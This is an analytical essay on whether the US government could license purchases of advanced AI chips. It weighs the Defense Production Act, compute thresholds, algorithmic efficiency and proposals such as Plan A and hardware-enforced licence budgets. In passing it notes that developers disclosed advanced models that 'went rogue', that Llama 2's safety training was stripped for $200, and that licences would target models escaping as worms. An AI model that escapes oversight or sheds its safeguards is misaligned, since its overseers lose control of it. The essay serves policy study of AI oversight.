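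A court case about an oil pipeline may soon make the law clearer. In March 2026 the Energy Department ordered the company Sable to "prioritize and allocate" pipeline services in California. Within days, oil was flowing for the first time in over a decade, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026). California sued Sable for trespassing on state property, and Sable asked a federal court to rule that the order freed it from complying with state law. A ruling for Sable would strengthen the government's general power to issue such orders, but it would not settle whether the government can use that power to keep chips from buyers, since the order was meant to get more oil moving.

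Even some people who want the government to use the Act for AI would keep this power in reserve. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that it might be more appropriate in an emergency. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

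Congress may narrow the Act. A House bill would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. A president who wanted to ration chips could still declare a national emergency, so the bill might make less difference than it first appears. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap funding law.

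### What Congress would have to do

The memo's short answer is that existing law could not support a full system of licences for AI hardware and models. That seems right for both a purchase licence and a government-contract condition. An agency can already write security rules into its own contracts, but a contract binds only the parties to it. To stop everyone else from buying chips, the government needs a law that applies to sellers or buyers in general. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. Requiring a permit for the AI industry's main input would surely raise such a question.

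A weaker and less demanding option is for the government to buy chips itself under another part of the Act, which permits purchases "for Government use or resale". It could presumably resell them only to companies that accept its conditions. But the fund for such purchases can carry over only $750 million, which would buy about 29,000 H100s at the 2025 price, or about 0.15% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of that year. The House bill would raise the limit to $2 billion.

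Chip companies could also agree among themselves to sell only to buyers who meet certain standards. Competitors who agree on whom to supply would normally risk an antitrust case, but the Act gives them a defence if the president approves the agreement. The memo describes how AI developers could create a voluntary "pseudo-licensing regime" this way, and chip sellers could perhaps do the same. A company that refused to join could still sell to anyone.

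Reporting is the easiest of the five instruments to defend under existing law, because the Act already allows the president to collect information about industry. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on this power. According to the memo, the order was unusual because it required continuous reports, whereas earlier surveys had examined an industry at one point in time.

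In 2026 the government has supervised AI mostly through existing powers and informal requests to developers, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Informal requests can work with a handful of model developers, but they would be a poor way to control chip purchases, which involve many buyers and resellers that officials have never met.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a university laboratory wants to use a National Institutes of Health grant to buy 64 H100s for research on medical images. US law distinguishes a grant, which supports work of public benefit, from a procurement contract, under which the government buys something for its own use. The laboratory would therefore have federal money but no government contract in the ordinary sense. Congress could count grants, but thousands of research groups would then qualify without any security checks. A purchase licence could handle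 this case more easily, by setting criteria for universities or exempting small purchases. In 90 days, 64 H100s could do only about one five-hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim, a compute governance researcher, suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, which would not include this laboratory either.

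A start-up that rents 500 H100s for a month never buys a chip, so a purchase rule might affect it only through the rental price. Congress could treat renting as a kind of purchase, but it would then need a different unit, such as chip-hours. The start-up uses 360,000 chip-hours (500 × 24 × 30), compared with roughly 70 million for the 10²⁶-operation training run. A cloud provider can count chip-hours fairly easily, though Heim pointed out that it generally cannot see what its customers are computing. Unlike a chip seller, the provider can also cut a customer off at any time. A licence for training runs would avoid the question of whether renting counts as buying.

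The biggest weakness of a government-contract condition is that a cloud provider could have a contract when its customers have none. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract. If that entitled them to buy unlimited chips and rent them to anyone, the condition would hardly restrict access to compute. It would mainly hurt smaller cloud companies and developers that wanted to own their chips. Congress could require every customer to have a government contract too, but most AI start-ups would then have nowhere to train a model. Or it could let contractors buy only the chips that their government work requires, as with rated orders, but the big cloud companies would then have to stop expanding most of their commercial AI business.

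A purchase licence also has to deal with cloud customers, and its conditions can partly do this. It could require a provider to identify large customers, report unusually large jobs and refuse service to a developer without a training licence. Heim described a similar arrangement for chips sent to American allies: "you only get these chips if you follow these rules."

A rule that applied only to Nvidia and its distributors would not cover second-hand sales. The seller of a used A100 may be a bankrupt start-up or a student selling it online, and neither has a compliance department. The allocation regulations would be little help, since they forbid rationing at the retail level. Congress could copy the nuclear rule and make every seller check the buyer's licence, but that is a heavy burden for the sale of one old chip. If single chips were exempt, however, a patient buyer could collect thousands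 of them from different sellers. Requiring a licence to possess more than a certain amount of computing power would address this better than a rule about each purchase, because the duty would fall on the buyer, and only the buyer knows how many chips they already have.

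## The argument for controlling AI through its chips

People who want the government to decide who may buy advanced chips mostly rely on one argument. It has four premises:

1. The most dangerous AI takes very large amounts of compute to create.
2. Governments can detect AI chips, withhold them and count them, and the chips come from few suppliers.
3. Control at the point of purchase acts before a dangerous model exists.
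4. Officials can tell acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones.

So restricting who may buy the chips lowers the risk.

The conclusion is only that the risk goes down, so the premises can have exceptions. One smuggled shipment doesn't refute the argument. To object well, a critic has to show that the exceptions are large, or growing so fast that the rule would soon be useless.

### How much compute dangerous AI needs

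Developers of the most capable models have kept buying more compute because it has kept producing better models. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Performance per dollar doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from higher spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If a dangerous ability appears only in models near the scale of the largest ones, anyone building such a model needs tens of thousands of chips.

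Some dangerous abilities may need far less computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ FLOP to train. On the same assumptions as the earlier estimates (chips running at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days), 33 H100s could do that much computation, and most purchase rules would exempt such a small order. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls could fail against a small specialised model that helped someone design a pathogen. They think the controls suit risks from a few enormous general-purpose models.

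Even for general-purpose models, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year as algorithms and data improve. Estimates of how fast it falls vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10, from data points that run from 2 to 400, and warns that the method is quite unreliable. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gets 60 with one way of weighting the data, which would halve the computation needed every two months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

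Developers often keep their training compute secret, so a single pair of models can greatly change an estimate of how fast training efficiency is improving. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a monthly trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 244 million a year (5¹²).

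### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and that Congress requires a licence to buy more than 5,000 H100s, the size Heim suggested for a registry. The training run needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, so the rule covers it. If training becomes g times more efficient each year, the run will need 32,500 ÷ gᵗ chips after t years. The rule no longer covers the run once that number falls below 5,000.

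| Yearly improvement | H100s needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 5,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16,250 | 8,130 | 4,060 | 32 months |
| 3 times | 10,800 | 3,600 | 1,200 | 20 months |
| 10 times | 3,250 | 325 | 33 | 10 months |
| 50 times | 650 | 13 | 1 | 6 months |

Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such thresholds at least once a year. At a tenfold improvement, a yearly review would come two months too late. A buyer willing to wait about 19 months wouldn't need better methods, because 5,000 H100s could finish the original run in that time.

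A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary companies over time, as they buy more compute. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects thresholds for frontier models to eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model below it while covering a lot of harmless work above it. Lowering the threshold helps catch the dangerous model but also covers more harmless work.

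Experts who have proposed international limits on AI training disagree about where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals to ban training above a fixed size, with thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to three years of progress at a rate of ten times a year.

Progress can also come in jumps. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text about seven times faster since February 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. This reflects larger training runs as well as better methods. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years' worth of research at once, with plenty of chips available.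 That may well be right, but an official who set a threshold in January would still have based it on the slower rate.

Measuring the model itself avoids some of these problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that perplexity is "directionally much better than just compute" because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. But a purchase rule can't use perplexity, since the model doesn't exist yet when its developer buys the chips.

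### Why the largest owners still matter

Efficiency helps large developers as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars, which buy f_h(i) operations at current chip prices. Its algorithms, f_a, turn those operations into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips and better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers who spend the most build systems with abilities that no earlier system had.

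If a leading company trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, a smaller one trains with 10²⁴, and better methods make compute ten times as effective each year for both, the smaller company could match the leader's current model in two years. By then, however, the leader could do with 10²⁶ FLOP what takes 10²⁸ today. If it had also increased its compute fivefold each year, its model would be as good as one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP today.

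A dangerous ability that needs a lot of compute will therefore probably appear first at one of the largest owners, and officials have only a few of those to watch. Restricting everyone else's chips then buys time. The delay in years is the logarithm of the gap in compute divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. For a company with a hundredth of the leader's compute, it is:

- 4.2 years if methods improve 3 times a year
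- 2 years if they improve 10 times
- 14 months if they improve 50 times

Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time to prepare defences. For instance, the leader's model could find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where a cure can be much harder to find than a poison. The leader's advantage also helps little once an ability reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and better ones have made little practical difference. The same may be true of models that give working instructions for a weapon, because the weapon is no less deadly if someone else has a cleverer model.

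The delay could be longer than these figures suggest if new methods help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer used compute 6.3 times as efficiently at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficiently at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues at larger scales, a small developer would gain less from each discovery. But as Epoch AI notes, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10²³.

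Distillation shortens the delay. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability with much less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the training compute. Someone has to build the large model first, so distillation is unlikely to produce the first dangerous one. But it lets a company catch up by buying the leader's answers instead of chips, which a chip purchase licence can't prevent. If the leader publishes its model, other companies don't need to buy its answers.

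### Compute after pretraining

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers now spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning. By 2025, the two stages probably used close to equal amounts of compute in xAI's Grok 4. Ball points out that many legal thresholds would have missed the first models to get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, although those models were plainly among the best. Giving a finished model more time to work on a problem can also make it more capable, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold puts any duty on developers for doing this.

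A purchase licence handles these changes better than a limit on pretraining, because it covers the chips however their owner uses them. The licence is much weaker against people who adapt a model someone else has trained. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

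### Finding, withholding and counting chips

Sastry and colleagues rest the case for governing compute on four properties of AI chips, which they compare with data, algorithms and skilled people.

Chips are detectable because a large number of them needs a big building and a lot of electricity. A system of 20,000 H100s draws over 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever has them can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption. Computing power is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but there is no good way to measure talent. The supply chain is also concentrated, with TSMC making nearly all the leading chips.

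The paper describes how a government could use these properties to know who is developing advanced AI (visibility), influence who gets the resources to do it (allocation), and respond when someone breaks the rules (enforcement). A purchase licence would help with all three. Officials would learn from applications who wanted chips, their decisions would affect who could train large models, and the threat of losing future purchases would give buyers a reason to follow the rules.

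A purchase licence would do each of these jobs imperfectly. An official who knows where a chip is still doesn't know what it is computing, and a company that already has enough chips may not mind being refused more. For enforcement, Sastry and colleagues describe a more flexible approach, in which cloud providers give customers large amounts of compute only if they meet conditions such as passing an audit, and cut off those that break the conditions. Sastry and colleagues don't recommend a purchase licence, and the 19 of them disagree about which of the paper's ideas would be desirable.

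Consumer cards are one way around a licence. Sastry and colleagues want to exempt them, partly to protect ordinary people's privacy, but concede that a determined buyer might link many gaming cards together. The tiny corp sells a $15,000 computer with the power of six such cards. Slow connections between these computers would waste much of their speed, perhaps leaving them at 10% of their rating rather than 40%. At 10%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 174,000 computers, or more than a million cards, and it would be hard to buy that many unnoticed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take only about 1,740 computers, at a cost of $26 million. The exemption would be a serious gap if, after two years of progress, a run of that size were enough to produce a dangerous ability.

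Several buyers could also stay below the limit individually and pool their chips over the internet. If the limit were 1,000 H100s, 33 buyers could in theory carry out the 10²⁶ run. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate any group of more than 16 H100s, which would raise the number of buyers needed to about 2,000. Connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre, and by early 2025 this kind of training had produced only what Ball calls "modestly sophisticated" models. But large AI companies and small groups keep publishing better methods. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

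Chips made in other countries are harder to control. A licence based on performance would apply to a Huawei chip in Texas but not to one in Shenzhen. Ball argues that US export controls have led China to invest more heavily in its own chips, and thinks a complete Chinese alternative is inevitable. A domestic licence would give China less reason to make that investment than an export ban does, but it might encourage American developers to build abroad.

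Barnett thinks restraint on AI development would have to be global, with ways for countries to check on one another. A domestic licence can't provide that, but it could lower the risk from developers in the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute. It might also make the United States more credible when it asks other countries to adopt similar rules.

### Acting before the model exists

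Stopping someone from training a dangerous model is much easier than stopping people from using it afterwards. Barnett writes that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can then run the model. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during ordinary training, so a company could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted them all. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

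Sastry and colleagues add that some harms can spread far beyond where a model runs. A criminal needs to run a model only once to get the design for a pathogen, and can then share the design widely. A model could also cause damage inside the company that built it before its release, so rules about what customers may do would come too late.

Governments usually prefer to punish harm after it happens, through fines or lawsuits, which leaves harmless activity alone. Sastry and colleagues think controls in advance make sense where the harm could be too great for any company to pay for. This is a reason to limit a purchase licence to catastrophic risks rather than also using it against spam or offensive images.

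However, approval at the time of purchase may come too early, because a company can buy chips in March to run a chatbot and decide in October to train a much more powerful model on them. Officials who approved the purchase would have no further say unless the licence also covered later use. Barnett's own plan for restraining AI relies mainly on monitoring data centres and limiting the size of training runs, and uses control over new chips to support those measures.

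A purchase rule by itself also does nothing about chips already sold. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If total capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, the chips sold before a rule began would make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. But 20 million H100-equivalents, all running, could still complete about 600 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days, and better methods would make the chips more useful over time.

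Most existing AI chips are easy to find, because five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% would come to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, some of them in China. A purchase licence would not cover existing chips in the United States, so Congress would need to add another rule, such as a duty to register them or a licence to possess them.

Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, and sees this as a reason to act soon. Every year of unrestricted sales puts more chips in more places. One of Barnett's recommendations is to sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. Refusing a sale would keep the chips where a government could find them if it later decided to stop development, though it might not stop any particular dangerous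 model.

This seems the better case for controlling purchases, since it doesn't require officials to predict what each buyer will do. But it puts an odd burden on small buyers, who would lose the right to own chips even though Pilz and colleagues' reasoning implies they are the least likely to build a dangerous model first. Barnett answers that nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, so governments should be cautious. The same reasoning could support almost any early restriction, and its strength depends on how much harm the restriction does. Small buyers who can rent what they need would lose less than those who need their own hardware for privacy or reliability.

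### Telling acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones

At the time of a sale, officials can check who owns the buyer, where the chips will go, how well the buyer protects its computers and whether it has broken rules before, but they can't check what the buyer will train next year. Export controls have the same weakness. Sastry and colleagues explain that these controls target whole countries and organisations because governments can't yet reliably monitor what people do with the chips, and harmless users lose access as a result.

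If dangerous buyers were rare, even a fairly accurate check would refuse many more harmless buyers than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 2,000 applicants would do something dangerous. A check that catches 80% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others would stop 8 dangerous buyers and about 100 harmless ones, and let 2 dangerous buyers through. That might be acceptable if a dangerous buyer could cause a catastrophe, especially if refused applicants could appeal or rent chips under supervision.

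Checks on chip buyers would work best against criminals, front companies and hostile governments. They would do less about well-known developers, who would pass easily but are the most likely to build a dangerous model first. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably qualify, although both have disclosed that some of their advanced models went rogue. For such companies, a purchase licence lowers the risk mainly through its conditions, such as safety tests before a large training run. With enough of these conditions, it becomes a licence for developers that the government enforces through chip sales.

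Ball would rather regulate developers directly. Ball thinks "compute governance simply is not suitable" for a broad domestic system, and that trying to deny compute to the domestic economy would be senseless. Rules for a company could cover all its models, its security and its internal practices, and would not go out of date whenever training methods changed. That is a good reason not to rely on chips alone. But officials still need to know which companies to regulate, and a new developer may not announce itself. Large chip purchases would be a useful early sign, and a reporting requirement might be enough to reveal them.

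### From a licence to a contract

The argument reasonably supports a licence for very large purchases, in the tens of thousands of H100s, provided that officials can change the limit quickly and the licence sets rules for what happens after the sale. The support weakens as the limit falls. A rule that applied to 33 chips would affect many universities and ordinary businesses, and anyone wanting to avoid it could use gaming cards instead.

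Requiring a government contract also assumes that having one is a good sign of safe conduct, but a contract mainly shows that an agency wants what the company makes. Officials may learn something about a contractor by working with it, but an agency that buys translation software has little reason to ask how the company tests a more powerful model it is training for other customers. A developer can even lose its contract for being cautious, as Anthropic risked in its dispute with the Pentagon.

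A contract requirement would make people less safe than a licence would, because it would turn away careful developers that have no contract and let in careless contractors. Congress could keep out the careless contractors by requiring both, but then the contract requirement's only effect would be to turn away buyers who had already passed the safety check.

Someone could defend that by arguing that fewer large developers would be safer even if all of them were careful. They might feel less pressure to race one another, and Aaronson's hope for a shared watermark depended on only a few companies needing to agree. Congress could get the same benefit by limiting the number of licences and giving them to the applicants with the best safety practices. A contract condition would instead reserve the chips for companies whose work an agency wanted to buy, which makes more sense as a way to supply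 the government with AI than as a way to make AI safe.

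## Proposals to license the buyers and owners of chips

Published designs for chip licensing range from a national licence for large owners to a treaty covering nearly every AI chip in the world. The most detailed design for the United States alone is *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, a short, anonymous, undated memo posted online. It probably dates from the spring of 2023, because it cites a paper from April 2023 and treats the Commerce Department's request for comments on AI accountability, which opened that month, as recent.

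### The 1,000-chip memo

Under the memo, the government would license large collections of chips, the training of powerful models, and the release of those models. The reasoning is that anyone can release a model by uploading a file anonymously, so officials need to know about a model before it is finished. To know about its training, they first need to know who has the chips.

The hardware licence would apply to anyone who gathers more than a certain number of chips, with 1,000 as the suggested threshold. Only chips above a set level of capability, such as the H100, would count. Licence holders would have to secure their computers against theft, and watch for and report large training runs on their chips.

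Whoever holds the chips must have the licence, so someone who bought 1,001 used chips from 1,001 students would still need one. An inspector might struggle to discover that this person held so many chips.

A very large training run would need a second licence. The suggested threshold is 10²⁷ "bit operations", an unusual unit. If one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the threshold is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That fits the proposal's description of a run of this size as just beyond the frontier of the time and costing over $10 million. The developer would have to use training methods that made the model less likely to reveal classified nuclear weapons information, design biological or cyber weapons, or escape as a computer worm. Independent evaluators would test the finished model before its release. The requirements would be lighter if the developer kept the model on its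 own servers, where it could fix problems later, than if it published the parameters.

The hardware threshold left a wide margin below the training threshold. At 40% efficiency, 1,000 H100s would take about five years to perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so nobody could realistically have trained a model of that size without first needing the hardware licence. The margin is now much smaller, because 1,000 GB300s, each at least roughly three times as fast as an H100, could do the same work in about 20 months. The training threshold has become outdated even faster, since GPT-6 Astra's training run is estimated at about 15 times that threshold. The proposal would have officials adjust the thresholds as technology changes, but it includes no schedule.

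A developer could also try to stay below both limits by training a model in segments. The release licence would therefore apply however the developer had made the model, and would be triggered by something simple, such as the model's number of parameters. At the time, a few dozen models had more than 100 billion parameters. The author conceded that licensing could do little about changes to a model after its publication, because one person can make them with very little hardware.

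Congress would explicitly create these powers, with criminal penalties for non-compliance, and one agency would handle tracking and licensing. The author expected this to take about two years and wanted the government to start with existing law. They suggested, for example, using the Defense Production Act to make companies report their chips and perhaps their training runs. Biden's executive order used the Act in a similar way later in 2023.

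One suggestion relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes data on nuclear weapons classified until the government declassifies it. A model that could produce such data might therefore be classified itself. The author thought that pointing this out to developers would give them a strong incentive to take part in licence reviews.

The Institute for Law & AI organised its July 2024 memo around the same three stages and described them in nearly the same words. By then, other groups were proposing their own versions.

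### Registries and licences for models

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the riskiest AI systems, but it never became law. The group also told a federal advisory committee that a registry of advanced chips would be a good initial step. The registry would record each chip's location, owner and use, and the size of the cluster it belonged to.

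Knowing the size of a cluster helps because sales records alone can't show whether someone has connected 2,000 chips in one building or spread them across 50 offices. But a registry alone would not let officials refuse anyone. If they learned that a careless company had assembled 50,000 chips, they would need another law to act.

ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a regulator that could refuse permission at a later stage. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence, and a developer would need the first before any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size would take about ten months on 1,000 H100s, so whether an owner of 1,000 chips needed this licence would depend on how it used them.

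### Eight H100s

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, everyone will die. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, they say it should be illegal for individuals to own more than about eight H100 chips without monitoring. They also want a ban on research into more powerful AI.

They chose such a low limit by comparing the consequences of setting it wrong. If the limit is too low, a few people can't finish some interesting projects, and few people would notice, since nine H100s cost at least $270,000. If it is too high, they expect human extinction. They therefore see little value in working out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes dangerous.

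The argument is persuasive if one accepts the paper's account of the danger, but it probably understates how many people the limit would affect. The university laboratory that wanted 64 H100s for medical images would have eight times the limit. The burden would depend on what monitoring involved. A small device that reported on the chips might be tolerable, but requiring the laboratory to move them into a guarded data centre would amount to a ban on owning them.

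The amount of training that eight chips can do is easy to estimate. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% efficiency, and with 31,536,000 seconds in a year:

- Eight chips, each second: 8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP
- Eight chips, over a year: 3.16 × 10¹⁵ × 31,536,000 ≈ 10²³ FLOP

That is about a ten-thousandth of the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the other proposed limits in the same way, using the H100's 2025 price of about $26,000.

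| Number of H100s | Cost of the chips | FLOP in a year | Time for a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Time for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Yudkowsky and Soares) | $0.2 million | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1,000 years | 9,400 years |
| 16 (treaty draft, below) | $0.4 million | 2.0 × 10²³ | 500 years | 4,700 years |
| 1,000 (2023 memo) | $26 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8 years | 75 years |
| 5,000 (Heim's registry) | $130 million | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 19 months | 15 years |

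These times assume that training methods stay the same. If methods improve tenfold a year, then after three years eight H100s could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ FLOP model within a year. That point would come after a little over six years if methods improve threefold a year, and after about 21 months if they improve fiftyfold. Eight H100s can already train specialised models such as AlphaFold 2.

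Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research, partly because they expect the limit on chips to become less effective as algorithms improve. They write that even if nobody could build new language models, people could study the existing ones and use what they learned to invent more efficient algorithms. A research ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because thinking about algorithms doesn't require a large building or an unusual amount of electricity.

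Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, have turned similar ideas into a draft international agreement. It would halt the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely. Countries would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest unmonitored group, 16 H100s, would need about five years to reach that limit.

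### Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a year-by-year scenario published on 9 July, contains the most ambitious recent design, called Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario is a recommendation, not the group's forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and companies don't build it until 2040.

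The two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and each could send inspectors to check on the other. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan as ordinary industrial regulation, lists its main rules for chips:

- Factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers, such as Google, also register and accept inspections, and need further permission to resell.
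- Data centres register, accept inspections and have very strong protection against cyber-attacks.
- Data centres that train models publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and can prove that they are running the code they claim to be running.
- Eventually, either government can halt the chips at any time.

After 2030 the two countries would also stop companies from training new models for public download. Developers would have to publish their research instead, so that another company with enough compute could build a comparable model.

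Unlike most purchase rules, Plan A covers chips that companies already own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the plan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Many are in data centres too large to hide, and officials could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could enter.

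The missing 1.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000, enough for about nine training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. By 2029 the number would probably be several times higher. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project on this scale would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the monitored projects would have so much more compute.

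That estimate depends on the secret project using fairly inefficient methods. But Plan A makes AI research public, so people working in secret could read about each improvement as it appeared. The plan is meant to limit this problem by getting more of its progress from additional chips and less from new methods. It is hard to predict whether thousands of researchers would cooperate with that.

Each country's power to halt the other's chips is meant to stop either from cheating. If China started a forbidden training run, for example, the United States could shut down China's AI chips, and China could shut down American ones in return. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed.

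*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that this would make it fairly easy for either country to cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The threat deters both sides only if both would suffer about equally. If China's economy depended less on AI chips, its leaders might see an advantage in shutting down everyone's chips. This seems a serious problem, especially during a military crisis, and it would get worse as the two economies came to rely more on AI.

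### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Plan A exempts consumer hardware at first. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to organise secretly. Astral Codex Ten adds that the largest successful training run across scattered sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and used AI chips rather than consumer devices.

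The exemption would change if production of consumer devices were on course to reach about twice its current level. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s. The governments could cap total production and let manufacturers trade permits, or have them redesign their chips so that nobody could use them to train AI. Redesigned chips would be exempt from the cap. Buyers would never need a licence, though they might pay more.

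Averaging across phones and laptops may make the exemption look safer than it is, because high-end gaming cards are far better suited to AI than phones are. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that a well-funded buyer could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years. The best ones cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Better policy and enforcement might cut the number a buyer could stockpile to about a third. A government serious about Plan A would probably have to track bulk sales of gaming cards long before it needed to consider phones.

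Plan A has no licensing stage for the United States alone. Before the agreement with China, the scenario includes only modest American reforms, such as a transparency law. Kokotajlo now thinks this may have been a mistake. He told Lawfare in August that serious domestic regulation should probably come first, because it might be easier to pass and would make an agreement with China more likely. A domestic purchase licence would then be a first step towards the plan.

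### How a chip could enforce its own licence

A licence would be much easier to enforce if the chip stopped working when the licence ran out. UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses the term hardware-enabled mechanisms for changes to chip design that help governments check or control how people use AI. In the version closest to a licence, a chip carries a limited budget of operations and needs permission to continue once it has spent them:

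1. The factory gives each chip a unique identity and stores the regulator's public key in it. The regulator keeps a matching private key secret.
2. The regulator writes a licence file that names the chip, sets its budget and includes a serial number. It then uses the private key to sign the file.
3. The chip uses the public key to check the signature. Without the private key nobody can forge a signature, and changing even one digit of the file makes the check fail. The chip also rejects any serial number it has already accepted, so the owner can't load the same budget twice.
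4. As the chip works, a built-in counter subtracts each operation from the budget.
5. Before the budget runs out, the owner applies for a renewal. If the regulator refuses, the chip stops or becomes very slow when the counter reaches zero.

If each budget were 10²¹ FLOP, an H100 running at 40% efficiency would use it up in about 29 days. To complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, 32,500 H100s would each need about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the regulator would have to renew every chip's licence three times, giving it three chances to stop the run. The regulator also wouldn't need a constant connection to the chips, which owners might see as a security risk.

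The regulator would have to track the combined budget of each owner's chips as well as the budget of each chip. An owner of 100,000 chips, each with a full budget, could use 10²⁶ FLOP before needing another renewal. Smaller budgets would reduce that amount but require more frequent renewals, and a fault in the renewal system could then shut down all users' computers, including a hospital's.

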